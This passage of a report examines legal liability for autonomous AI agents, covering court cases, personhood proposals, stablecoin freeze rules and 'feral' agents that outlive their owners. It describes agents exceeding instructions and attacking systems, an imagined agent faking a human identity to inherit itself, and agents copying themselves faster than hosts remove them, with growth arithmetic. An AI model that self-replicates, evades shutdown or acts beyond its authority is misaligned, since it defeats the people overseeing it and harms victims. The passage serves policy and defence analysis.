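Even a perfect technical record does not settle who should pay. Blycha and colleagues call this problem the "legal attribution gap". Existing protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly gave it authority. They want governments to require a registry that ties each agent to a legal person. They are promoting their own design, so they have an interest in presenting the gap as large.

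*AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't say who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. In February, Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* found no specific British guidance on that question.

But existing law still applies. American law doesn't treat an AI system as a legal person, so courts have to attribute what it does to a person or company, as Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* expects courts to start with the rules for human agents, such as brokers. Under those rules, an agent's act binds a company if the company authorised it, acted in a way that led an outsider to reasonably believe it had, or knowingly accepted the benefits afterwards.

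Courts have considered claims against several kinds of company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That year, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Qu and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Neither American decision settled who was liable.

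A company might argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent would do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that this could leave victims without a remedy, since they can't sue the agent and its owner may escape liability. Blycha and colleagues think the defence is weak, because negligence depends on whether the company should have foreseen that kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. After so many published incidents, a company can hardly say it never imagined that an agent might exceed its instructions. This seems right where a victim knows whose agent caused the harm, but it doesn't help a victim who can't find out.

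Even when everyone knows whose agent acted, it may also be difficult to prove what the principal authorised. According to Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, disputes will increasingly depend on such proof. Gong recommends that firms record who operates each agent, what it is able and permitted to do, how it came to take an action, and who can stop or reverse that action. Several systems record some of this, but Gong finds no common standard for the evidence.

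Politicians and companies are assigning responsibility for agents differently. In October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that use them to civil and criminal liability when agents hack computer systems, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). One large AI provider's contract makes the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract may decide which of the two companies finally pays, but it generally can't remove the rights of a victim who never signed it.

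The bill followed several attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case could help establish what precautions the law requires of a developer whose agents cause harm while still under its control.

### Property, companies and legal personhood

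An agent can control money by holding the only key to a wallet, but an American court would not recognise the agent as the owner. The agent can't sue a thief who takes the money or be sued by a person it cheats.

Companies can own property and appear in court, so an AI with no owner might try to operate through one. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) concludes that such an AI can't set up a corporation under existing rules without legal persons to oversee it. The AI might in theory create a partnership or a limited liability company with no members. Even if the law allowed a company with no people in it, courts could hold the AI's original creator strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

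Legislators could instead make the agent itself a legal person. *Operational Agency* (2026) summarises the arguments. Supporters say this would give victims somebody to sue. Critics answer that the state can't jail an agent and that the agent may have nothing to pay with. A developer could exploit this by giving a risky agent its own legal identity and very little money, so that someone with a million-dollar claim could recover only a few hundred dollars from it.

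Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal identity that would let courts sue, fine and restrain an agent and require it to carry insurance. People who enabled the agent or profited from it would remain liable. This avoids the worst problem, but it works only if a court can seize the agent's money or tokens, or reach one of those people.

Lawmakers could also require every agent to have a human or corporate guardian. That would be simpler and would suit most commercial agents, which already have a principal. Law-abiding developers would comply, but the agents that most need a guardian would probably still lack one.

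### Identity checks and stablecoin rules

Stablecoin law gives governments a more practical way to reach agents' money. The GENIUS Act became law in July 2025 and takes effect on 18 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the act allows only approved issuers to offer payment stablecoins in the United States. An issuer may be a bank's subsidiary or another company with federal or state approval, and foreign issuers can register. An agent with no legal identity couldn't get approval by itself.

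The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, noted in its proposed rules in the Federal Register (2026) that some issuers could already freeze funds or block transactions. According to a Senate Banking Committee fact sheet written before the Act passed, the Act would require issuers to keep the technical ability to freeze and burn tokens.

The OCC became the first regulator to finish its rule, on 21 October 2026, according to The Block's *First out the gate* (2026). The rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption, but not money laundering or sanctions. The Treasury proposed requirements for those two areas in April. Issuers would have to be able to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig. This would apply even after the first buyer transfers a token to someone else, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose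 Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The requirements would take effect a year after a final rule is published, according to Mondaq.

Regulators have proposed rules for token issuers to identify their customers. An issuer can check a customer who buys tokens from it, but an agent may receive those tokens from another wallet and never become the issuer's customer. The issuer could then freeze the agent's tokens without knowing who was behind the agent.

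The rules do less to repair harm. The Legal 500's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026) reports that some commenters asked the OCC to apply the consumer laws that govern bank and credit card disputes. The OCC declined to say whether those laws cover stablecoin issuers, so the customer who lost $900 still doesn't know whether they have a right to a refund.

The Act may also influence what kind of money agents create. It defines a payment stablecoin as a token that an issuer must redeem for a fixed amount. A token with no issuer and no promise of redemption falls outside this definition. If agents wanted to avoid the stablecoin rules, they would have a reason to choose this kind of token, which is also the hardest to freeze. But its value would change, a serious drawback for an agent that pays its bills in dollars.

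### Agents that outlive their principals

Most of these safeguards assume that a responsible person is alive and paying attention. An agent that uses its principal's bank card will probably stop when the bank closes the account. An agent with its own wallet and income could continue, and nothing on the blockchain would show that its principal had died.

In a piece of speculative design, Hu and Fangting call such an agent "feral", like a domestic animal that has returned to the wild. It keeps the abilities its owner gave it, but nobody watches or corrects it. Its behaviour may then drift towards whatever earns enough to pay for its servers. If the money runs out, the agent stops, but on the systems they imagine, somebody could revive it decades later by sending it more.

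Hu and Fangting imagine solving this with a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. When the owner died, the agent would pass to the heir or, if there was none, to a new owner chosen by vote. They also look for ways around these rules. A thief might falsely report a death to inherit a valuable agent, or an agent might create a fake human identity and inherit itself. Each stronger check would bring back an institution, such as a registrar or a court, that blockchains are meant to do without.

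The story identifies a real omission, though it isn't evidence that this will happen. A company can plan for an employee's death because other people have access to its accounts. The sole holder of an agent's keys would have to arrange something similar in advance. A simple precaution would be to make the agent's spending permission expire unless a person renews it each year. This would work without anyone having to prove whether the principal was alive, although a forgotten renewal would also stop a useful agent.

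Hu and Fangting compare the remaining options to controlling invasive species. If nobody can shut down a feral agent directly, stablecoin issuers can still freeze its money and other services can refuse to deal with it. These measures work only while the agent needs something from a company that is willing to act.

Copying makes the problem harder. Qu and colleagues write that a group of agents can persist when new copies appear faster than anyone removes the old ones. These two rates matter more than the number of copies running on a given day. If a group starts with 100 copies, and each week hosts remove 30 percent and the group adds 20 percent, it shrinks by a tenth a week and takes most of a year to fall below one copy. If the group adds 40 percent instead, it grows by a tenth a week. Removing half of the 100 copies in one operation would then set the group back by less than eight weeks.

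Governments and companies can slow copying as well as remove copies faster. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated server purchases, adding costs for fully automated buyers, and asking for a human in sensitive cases. These measures would also inconvenience honest businesses whose agents rent servers. Freezing an agent's funds also slows copying, because every copy needs money to run.

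Human oversight is easiest while agents depend on a few large cloud companies. Blycha and colleagues cite October 2026 research from Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without a data centre. If that proves practical, the owners of ordinary computers would also have to find and remove copies, and they have far less time and expertise than a cloud company.
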